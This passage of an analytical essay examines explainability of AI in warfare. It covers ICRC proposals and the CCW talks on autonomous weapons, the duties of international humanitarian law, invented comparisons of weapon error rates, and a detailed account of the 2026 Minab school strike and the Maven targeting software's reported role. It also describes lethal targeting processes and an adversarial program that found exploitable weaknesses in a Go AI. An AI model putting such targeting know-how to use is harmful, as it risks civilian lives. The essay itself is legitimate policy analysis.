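The defeat also shows that people can learn tactics from machines. Pelrine belonged to a team that had trained a second program to search for weaknesses in KataGo. He studied that program's games, worked out its tactic, and then used it himself against a superhuman opponent. In one respect this is stronger evidence than the grandmasters' puzzles, because Pelrine's tactic won games, while a right answer to a puzzle meant only that the player agreed with AlphaZero. However, the tactic does not work against competent people, and the program that discovered it was generally poor at Go. Armed forces might learn more from agents trained to defeat a particular enemy system than from agents trained to fight well against everyone, provided they can build an accurate enough copy of that system to train against.

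Work on AI in war games has lately turned towards language models. On 28 November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran its first AI-enabled war game experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes it as a test of whether people and AI can work together in war games, and of how well language models do the jobs involved in running one. The experiment's results should help the centre decide where to use AI in training and planning, which is a different aim from extracting new tactics from an agent that has learned to fight.

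It is an open question whether any armed force has adopted a tactic that it learned by explaining an AI agent's behavior. Public announcements would be a poor guide, because a force with an effective new tactic has good reason to hide it from its opponents.

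## The proposal to bar weapons whose effects cannot be explained

FOI's third reason for wanting explanations was that armed forces must use AI lawfully. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later protocols, and customary rules that bind every state. None of these treaties mentions explainability. On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, recommended a new treaty. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the treaty should ban autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

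The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors measure something such as heat, shape or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings match a stored description called a target profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives examples such as landmines, guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. The definition leaves out decision support systems, so the ban would not apply to software like Lavender. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) stresses that it wants to ban only the least acceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

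The exact wording matters for a weapon whose behaviour people can predict but not explain. The 2021 version would make it illegal because it fails one of three conditions. By 2025 the ICRC also wanted users to be able to explain how the weapon functions, which is a stricter demand because tests can show what a weapon hits without showing how it picks its targets. But in a revision of the 2025 paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote "understood, predicted or explained", which could mean that a weapon is illegal only if it fails all three. The ICRC probably did not intend this, since the 2025 paper already uses both "and" and "or", but a treaty would have to settle which applies.

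### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

By July 2026 the convention's expert group had a draft set of rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes two of them as essential to keeping weapons from being indiscriminate. Paragraph 32 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Paragraph 39(c) would require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the way these weapons work. Explainability had moved from the ban to a list of requirements for the weapon's whole life cycle.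 The ICRC accepted this and called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. It complained more that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, or limit the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

The draft was weakened before the experts adopted their report in September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the adopted report as heavily watered down. In November the convention's review conference had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating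 one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, recounts how the text was weakened during the last night. By 3.30 in the morning on 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. For now, existing rules do not mention explainability, so anyone who believes that the law requires explainable weapons has to infer the requirement from them.

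### What existing law requires people to know

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021) examines these rules in the order they affect a weapon, from development to the aftermath of an attack. The following table combines its analysis with the ICRC's.

| Duty | Who has to know | When | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The person who activates the weapon | Before activation | What could trigger a strike, anywhere and at any time while the weapon is active |
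| Proportionality | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before the attack | The civilian harm to expect and the military advantage to weigh it against |
| Precautions | Planners, commanders and operators | Before and during the attack | Whether the target is lawful, whether another method would do less harm, and whether to call off the attack |
| Weapons review | The state's reviewers | Before adoption, and after any change in how the weapon selects targets | Whether the weapon would be lawful in its normal or expected use |
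| Investigation | Commanders, investigators and courts | After a suspected violation | What went wrong and who could have foreseen it |

The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A soldier with a rifle chooses a particular target, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it. The ICRC therefore argues that the user must make sure, when activating the weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. It bases its case for explainability on this duty and on Additional Protocol I of 1977, which forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC reasons that people can limit only the effects they can anticipate, so they must know what will trigger a strike. For that, they need to understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile and the ways it can fail. The ICRC concludes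 that using a weapon without this knowledge is "tantamount to blind firing".

The argument is convincing on prediction but weaker on explanation, because people can often predict what a weapon will do without knowing why. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Kwik and van Engers cite the case as an example of judging a conventional weapon by its accuracy. Test firings can show how widely rockets scatter, and an explanation of the scatter would not have made it lawful to fire the Orkan at Zagreb.

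The ICRC's better example is guided bombs. A commander who knows whether a bomb follows GPS signals or a laser can work out whether jamming or smoke will send it off course. Nobody can test a weapon against every trick an enemy might try, so it helps to know how the weapon works. For a guided bomb, one sentence in a training manual can explain this. A neural network is harder to explain, because its target profile is whatever it learned from its training pictures. The target may be specified as "tank" when the network has learned to recognise the tracks that tanks leave in mud, much as the classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues recognised snow instead of wolves. Explanation methods can reveal such a mistake, and so can a test with tanks on a paved road.

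Some problems of distinction would remain even if people understood the network perfectly. A civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so, and it looks the same the next day when it carries refugees. The ICRC adds that a soldier putting down a weapon to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one about to fire. The ICRC therefore wants separate limits on what autonomous weapons may target.

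To judge proportionality, a commander needs estimates of harm more than explanations of the weapon's decisions. The rule forbids an attack if the civilian harm that "may be expected" would be excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated". If a weapon will make up to 20 strikes and tests put its error rate at 5%, the commander should expect about one strike on a wrong object, and then needs to know how many people are likely to be near it. A saliency map does not provide that information. The ICRC proposes limiting the number of strikes, and the area and time in which the weapon is active, so that a commander can make such an estimate.

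The duty to take precautions is the one that an explanation during the attack might help an attacker meet. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A highlighted image could give an operator a reason to stop. But "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The ICRC therefore puts more weight on whether a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. It adds that if a weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the attacker to choose a different one.

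### What reviewers can learn from tests

Article 36 of the Protocol requires its member states to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds other states, but the ICRC considers such reviews critical for them too. The ICRC derives the need for explainability most directly from these reviews. Reviewers have to anticipate how the weapon will operate, so the ICRC concludes that it must be "understandable, predictable and explainable".

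Kwik and van Engers accept that the law does not require a perfect weapon, since none has ever existed. But they doubt that even thorough testing can establish on its own how an opaque system will perform in a real battle, because nobody can list all the situations in which it might fail. They compare explanations to the working a student has to show in an exam, which reveals whether the student understood the problem or got the right answer by luck.

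Some arithmetic shows how serious the difficulty is. Suppose reviewers want to be 95% confident that a weapon errs in fewer than 1% of engagements. If it makes no errors in testing, the number of tests $n$ they need is the smallest one for which

$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

because $0.99^n$ is the chance that a weapon with a 1% error rate would get through $n$ tests without an error. The answer is 299, which a test range could manage. But the result holds only for the conditions in the tests. With ten conditions that may or may not be present, such as dust, rain, darkness or smoke, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing each one separately would take about 306,000 engagements.

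Explanations can reduce the number of tests needed by suggesting which conditions matter. If attributions show that a network relies on the heat of a vehicle's engine, reviewers should concentrate their tests on cold engines and hot backgrounds. They would still need those tests because attributions can mislead. An explanation helps the review but is not a condition of legality. A state that could run enough realistic tests, or that used the weapon only in a few well-tested conditions, might not need one.

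Reviewers can also approve a weapon with restrictions on its use. Kwik and van Engers see this as the way to tell commanders what developers have learned, since commanders lack the time, and usually the training, to audit a network. In the Patriot incidents, they say, developers paid too little attention to finding weaknesses, so operators never heard of them. They think it is probably enough for commanders to understand how inputs affect the weapon's behaviour. Test results come close to showing this, provided the tests cover different conditions and the commander sees more than an average.

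A weapon that keeps learning after its review is a harder case. The ICRC argues that any change in how it selects or attacks targets calls for a new review, and that a weapon whose functioning can change during an attack is likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the network once training ends. Kwik and van Engers note that a frozen weapon loses some versatility because it cannot adapt to a new enemy tactic.

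### After something goes wrong

Explanations of single decisions are most useful after an attack. States have to stop violations from recurring and prosecute people for the gravest ones. If a weapon hits an ambulance, investigators have to find out why before they can correct the other copies of its software. This may be impossible if the weapon destroyed itself in the strike and sent back no data. If it sent back its sensor data, investigators could run the network on altered versions of the scene to see which changes affect its output. This requires traceability, meaning records that let them reconstruct what happened.

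Criminal trials raise a further problem, because courts rarely punish people for results they could not have known about. Kwik and van Engers point out that the International Criminal Court requires a defendant to have known that the result would occur in the ordinary course of events. They compare this with a US case against Michael Coscia, a trader whose program placed false orders to manipulate prices. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for this function. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned to place false orders by itself, a conviction would have been doubtful. A commander could similarly benefit from not knowing how a weapon works.

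Explaining the weapon's decision afterwards would not remove this defence, because the court has to decide what the commander knew or could have foreseen before the attack. A written warning that the weapon often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers would be much better evidence of that. Testing could produce that warning even if nobody discovered why the weapon made the mistake.

Kwik and van Engers conclude that IHL does not explicitly prohibit opaque AI, but that a state could hardly use a fully opaque weapon and still meet all these duties. This seems right if "fully opaque" means that nobody can say how the weapon will respond to different conditions. If the term covers any network whose inner workings nobody understands, the conclusion is too strong, because most of the duties in the table depend on knowing what the weapon will do.

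### A choice between two weapons

The possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability matters more in a weapon because an error can kill civilians. Asser Institute (2024) reports that Kwik and van Engers have since proposed a guideline, derived from existing principles of IHL, for balancing performance against explainability. Those principles can conflict, since the duty to minimise civilian harm seems to favour the weapon that makes fewer errors, while the duties to foresee and investigate harm favour the one that people understand better.

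An invented example shows that the conflict can be smaller than it looks. System A makes 4 errors in 100 engagements, and nobody can find a pattern in them. System B makes 7 errors in 100, 5 of them in the 10 engagements that take place in dust. The table shows how A's errors would be distributed on average if dust did not affect its performance.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10 engagements in dust | 0.4 | 5 |
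| Errors in 90 engagements in clear air | 3.6 | 2 |
| Errors in all 100 engagements | 4 | 7 |
| Error rate if the user holds fire in dust | 4.0% | 2.2% |

A commander who holds fire in dust leaves B with 2 errors in 90 engagements, while the same order does not lower A's error rate. The duty to choose the less harmful means would then favour B, even though B is less accurate overall and a buyer who compared only the totals would choose A. But holding fire also gives up the 5 of the 10 dusty engagements that B would have got right. If the targets are missiles approaching a hospital ship, giving up those 5 could be worse than accepting A's errors.

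Nobody needs to understand B's network to discover this. A tester only has to record the weather and count. The pattern is also too strong to be a coincidence. If dust made no difference and the 7 errors fell at random among the 100 engagements, the chance that at least 5 would fall among the dusty 10 is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}\binom{90}{2} + \binom{10}{6}\binom{90}{1} + \binom{10}{7}}{\binom{100}{7}} \approx \frac{1}{15{,}600}$$

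where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ engagements out of $n$. The advantage of B over A in clear air is much less certain. With so few errors, B's true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 7.8%, and A's overall rate anywhere from 1.1% to 9.9%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 2.2% and 4%, testers would need about 1,500 engagements with each system. More testing would settle this, and an explanation would not.

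Explanations would be useful if the testers had missed something. If they had tested only in clear weather, an attribution showing that B relies on a vehicle's wheels would suggest a test in which dust hides the wheels. They might also have mistaken the cause of the failures. If all the dusty engagements took place in the late afternoon, the low sun could be the real cause, and holding fire in dust would leave the weapon unreliable whenever the sun was low. Knowing why B fails in dust would also help a commander guess whether it will fail in smoke or snow.

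System A may not be inherently unpredictable either. Its errors could follow a pattern that nobody has thought to look for, and explanations might help to find it. Until someone does, a commander can predict how often A will fail but not when. The ICRC's proposal does not specify whether that is enough. If users had to be able to explain every error, B would be barred too, because its 2 errors in clear air have no explanation. Which systems the proposal would bar therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "sufficiently", which has no agreed measure.

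### Wood's case against the demand

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are valuable to those who design and repair AI weapons but much less so to those who use them in battle. FOI makes the same judgement about who benefits, but Wood also thinks that demanding explainability could make the use of such weapons less responsible.

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile flies towards a radar signal, and close-in guns respond mainly to an object's speed and heading. Users need to know when these weapons work and when they do not, and training can teach them this. Even an opaque system may be acceptable if a targeting mistake is unlikely. Wood cites the air combat programs that followed AlphaDogfight, since a dogfight between jet fighters offers few chances to hit the wrong target.

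Wood also questions what people mean when they call a weapon unpredictable. Nobody can say in advance what a drone mapping a network of tunnels will do, because nobody knows what it will find, but the same would be true of a soldier. The test should be whether people can predict the drone's behaviour in a given situation. This useful clarification fits System B, whose user cannot know whether there will be dust but does know what to do if there is.

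If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. A list of possible explanations prepared beforehand would be either too long to use or too short to cover the situations the weapon might meet. If a person does supervise it, a brief explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long. Explanations can also look informative when they are not. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the heat map showing why a picture might contain a Siberian husky was nearly identical to the one showing why the same picture might contain a flute.

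Wood thinks armed forces should instead treat an opaque weapon somewhat as they treat a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind but, after training with it for a long time, knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, and doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger much. An animal psychologist might be better than the handler at explaining dogs in general but worse at predicting what the handler's dog will do.

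The comparison with dogs supports the claim that people can predict behaviour without explaining it, but it has limits. Unlike a dog, a weapon can change overnight with a software update, which can make its operator's experience out of date. Many loitering munitions destroy themselves on their first strike, so an operator would have to learn from other copies. Those copies should behave more alike than two dogs do, but rare failures may not appear in training at all. A dog handler also knows from experience what dogs in general are like, while a network can fail because of something no person or animal would notice.

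Even if explanations are useless during an attack, seeing them in training may help handlers gain the familiarity that Wood wants, as it seems to have done for the players in Charles River's StarCraft II study.

Wood also worries that explainability will become an "ethical check box". Commanders might assume that anyone can operate a weapon that provides explanations, and cut the training that would have taught operators its quirks. Charles River's pedestrian-recognition test, in which explanations improved trust but not prediction, gives this worry some support. The danger is real, but any requirement can become a formality, including one for training, and the Patriot failures happened even though the crews had trained.

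Wood and the ICRC disagree less than they seem to. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC asks users to understand the sensors, the target profile and the risk of error in the circumstances of use. Wood's handler would need to know much of this too. Neither asks an operator to follow a calculation through the layers of a network. They differ mainly on whether the law should make explanation a separate requirement or treat it only as one way to achieve predictability. On the evidence from the individual duties, Wood's position is stronger for the person who activates the weapon and the ICRC's for the reviewer who has to approve it.

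### National and NATO principles

Some armed forces have adopted explainability or something like it as policy. The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under one of them, "traceable", relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Wood notes that the department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons also treats explainability as a relevant factor in their development and use. NATO's 2021 strategy for AI lists "explainability and traceability" as a single principle, under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. The British principle of "understanding" followed in 2022.

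These are policies, which a government can change without asking other states. None of the principles specifies how well someone has to understand a system or what test an explanation has to pass. Combining explainability with traceability also makes it easier to provide traceability while neglecting explainability. A developer could document every training image, test result and software version and still not know why the network fires at one lorry and not at another. Those records would still be useful, because a reviewer could use them to find System B's problem with dust, and an investigator could use them to show that the commander had received a warning.

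## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The US military was using AI extensively to plan its strikes, and critics quickly blamed AI for the deaths. Later reporting points mainly to an old database entry that still listed the school as part of the base. Most explanation methods take a system's input data as given, so it is hard to detect a false entry with them.

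### The missiles and the dead

*When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school that morning, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. According to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible, but offered no evidence. The missiles were Tomahawks, and as far as analysts know, only the United States used Tomahawks in this war.

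Just Security counts three missiles, while a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school was hit twice. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article by the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the mission's report, says the mission considered the building "the intended point of impact". If so, the weapons worked and hit where American staff had aimed them, rather than straying from the base next door.

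Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and that the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the number at 165 or more in March, and Iranian state media reported 168. A March statement by the International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of lawyers, gives a figure of at least 175. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, says there has been no final accounting. The UN mission's count is probably the most reliable because it followed months of investigation.

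### A note in the wrong tool

The school building once belonged to the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the armed forces, still classified the building as military in 2026. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, reportedly worked out coordinates from the DIA's entry without checking it against recent images or intelligence.

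The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a software tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

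The dates suggest that old pictures were only part of the problem. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. It would therefore date from about 2019, three years after the conversion, and should already have shown a school. Newer pictures would have helped only if someone had compared them with pictures from before 2013, or had looked at them without assuming that the label was right. Former officials similarly told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers who did not compare old and new photographs had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

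This account rests largely on anonymous officials, but more than one newspaper has its own sources for it. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, and attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. However, AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, cites the UN mission as saying that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Associated Press story on the same UN report mentions no commander. If Reuters is right, staff had a second reason for the strike, and correcting the old entry might not have stopped it.

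### What the Maven Smart System does

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. It combines satellite imagery, radar, human intelligence and other data, and uses language models to summarise documents. Albergotti reports that it can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them, including the fuel and munitions required. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven is a decision support system, so commanders decide whether to strike, and military lawyers examine the target lists.

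Nobody disputes that the US used AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by US forces in 38 days.

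It is much less clear whether AI played any part in choosing this target. Former officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame. They said the base was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the school site for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

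Both accounts could be true, because software can recommend a site from an old list without any neural network having examined the building. Older Pentagon figures on the accuracy of Maven's image recognition therefore have little bearing on Minab. Air Force Times gives these as about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts.

Even if Maven recommended the site, staff may have been going to strike it anyway, in which case Maven only passed the error along. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. But a person who makes the final decision can still be relying on the software.

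### What an explanation could have shown

Suppose a model scores possible targets on three inputs: the database classification, the distance to a known base, and the building's appearance in a satellite image. In this example, with invented figures, the school scores 0.90, with 0.60 from the classification, 0.25 from the distance and 0.05 from the image. A reviewer reading a faithful attribution would see that the site scored highly because the DIA classified it as military and it was next to a naval base, and both would look like good reasons.

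A counterfactual explanation, such as "the software would not have recommended the site if the database had listed a school there", would be a little more useful. It shows the reviewer which entry matters, but gives no reason to think the entry is false. Any method that uses only a model $f$ and its inputs $x$ must give the same explanation for a barracks and a school with the same $x$, so better attribution methods cannot remove this limit.

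The reviewer needed to know where the classification came from. Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, how old it is and who has changed it. Journalists have since reported enough to suggest what a provenance display for the school could have contained.

| Item | What the display could have shown |
|---|---|
| Classification | Military, part of the naval base |
| Source of the classification | Defense Intelligence Agency |
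| Age of the imagery | About seven years |
| Conflicting intelligence | Analyst's note of changes at the site, 2019 |
| Conflicting public sources | A school, in Iranian business listings and online |

The age of the data alone might not have stopped anyone. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If many entries are that old, staff will see so many age warnings that they learn to click past them. A warning that sources conflict is better because it should be rarer and concerns the particular building.

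But the display could have included the 2019 note only if someone had first linked the analyst's tool to the target database. Most of the work of producing this explanation would have been ordinary data maintenance. Some targeting experts want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any mismatch. Neither remedy requires anyone to understand how a neural network works internally. Experiments like Hood's could give analysts conflicting sources to test whether busy staff would act on such warnings.

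Provenance would also help to prevent double counting. Just Security warns that Maven, or a similar tool, may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. Some invented figures show how much this could matter. If 0.3% of the military buildings in a database pass into civilian use each year, then among entries that nobody has checked for seven years, the share that are wrong is

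$$1 - 0.997^{7} \approx 0.02$$

or about one in 50. The odds that such an entry is right are 49 to 1.

Now suppose that software recommends one of these sites. If it judged buildings from fresh evidence, and recommended 90% of the military ones and 10% of the civilian ones, the odds would improve to

$$49 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 441 \text{ to } 1$$

and about 2 in every 1,000 recommended sites would be civilian. If the software instead relied on the same old entry, it would recommend military and civilian buildings alike. The odds would stay at 49 to 1, and about 20 in every 1,000 recommended sites would be civilian. A reviewer who took the recommendation for a second opinion would underestimate the danger by a factor of about nine.

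### Verifying a thousand targets

Just Security argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires at least reasonably current data. It finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with this duty, because the building could not move, the US could observe it, and unclassified images showed its civilian use. Under American doctrine, targeting officers are also supposed to review intelligence from all sources rather than just accept an inherited classification. Military lawyers take part at every level of command, but a lawyer who reads the same outdated entry will find nothing wrong with it.

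Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that staff have very little time to review the intelligence on each target and that mistakes will follow. Lack of time is a serious concern for targets that appear in the middle of a battle, but a weaker excuse for mistakes about a fixed site on the first day of a war. If checking current images and public sources takes half an hour per target, 63 people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The later average of about 340 targets a day would require 22 people.

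The half hour is a guess, and difficult sites would take longer. But Albergotti describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse images for such lists. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, American staff had years to check the school.

Skilled people may have been scarcer than time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. The armed forces also have an optional process, called target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target. It is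 unclear whether anyone requested it before the strike.

### The investigations

The US opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary inquiry had pointed to American forces. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported in June that the investigation was in its final stages. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the investigation's findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released them when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

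In March more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask about the use of AI in the strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. In July lawmakers demanded the release of the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by 26 October when the findings would be published. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date.

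In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), a news article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. Some lawyers also disagree with the mission, as the title of Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) shows. Just Security considers a war crimes case under the statute of the International Criminal Court unlikely to succeed, because the statute requires intent and knowledge. It considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, if investigators can tie the failure to a particular person.

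Investigators need traceability because all these legal questions depend on what particular people knew. They need records to establish which version of the database entry staff saw, whether anyone who handled the target could have read the 2019 note, and whether anyone reassessed the site between the missiles. These records can also clear people, since an officer who received an entry with no sign of conflicting information is less to blame than one who dismissed a warning.

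To determine Maven's part in the strike, investigators would need its recommendation and the data it held at the time. They could then run the same version again with the site's classification changed to "school". If Maven no longer recommended the site, the old classification was decisive in its recommendation. Investigators would still have to find out whether the staff chose the site for the same reason, for example by checking whether it was on the strike list before Maven recommended it and how long reviewers spent on it. If such records exist, only people inside the government can see them. The Pentagon's secrecy is therefore probably a bigger reason that outsiders do not know Maven's role than the difficulty of interpreting neural networks.

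### Whether to blame the AI

Some lawyers think the debate has focused too much on whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but can amplify existing failures and make them routine by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Feldstein adds that design flaws can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. On this view, opacity makes it harder to hold people accountable because each person can blame an output that nobody fully examined.

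The opposite worry is that talk of AI distracts from ordinary failures of upkeep and review. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series of American strikes that the government called tragic mistakes or incidents. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. Another killed ten civilians there in 2021, seven of them children. Just Security cites the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the US reportedly relied on an outdated map. That strike shows that stale data and weak checks can cause such a disaster without a system like Maven.

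The evidence so far supports Crootof on the cause of the Minab strike, since the false entry and the unread note would have existed without AI. Amplification is still a concern, because if 2% of entries are wrong, a staff that strikes ten times as many targets will make ten times as many of these mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such civilian deaths often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies how the military already works.

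Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible, but only if someone had used the software to check the site. The military already had computer vision that could compare satellite images of a site over time. According to the experts Albergotti consulted, reviewers would normally request that comparison after noticing something odd about a target, so they were unlikely to request one for an entry that nobody doubted.

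## Radar target recognition that relied on the background

The false entry behind the Minab strike was in the data that went into the targeting software, but a neural network can also go wrong because of the data it learned from. The most often told example is about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network got every test photograph right, then did no better than chance on a new set. In the original set, all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

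The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects many versions that differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether they were photographed under cloud or sun. None leads back to a report of the experiment. The story likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that some fifty years earlier he had heard a talk about a network that could detect tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. The essay's best guess is that the talk described work for the Army by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford. Their team was interested in processing that removed overall brightness from the photographs, so their network may have been unable to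 make that mistake.

The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail this way. Developers now vary the brightness of training pictures, start from networks already trained on a million other photographs, and draw heat maps that would show if the network was ignoring the tank. It asks why, if the problem is so common, people keep repeating a fiction instead of citing real cases. Radar research has a well-documented case, although it concerns a research benchmark and not a weapon in service.

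### Ten vehicles on grass

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft receives along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but the images are hard to read. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam does not reach. The ground around it appears as speckle, which radar engineers call clutter.

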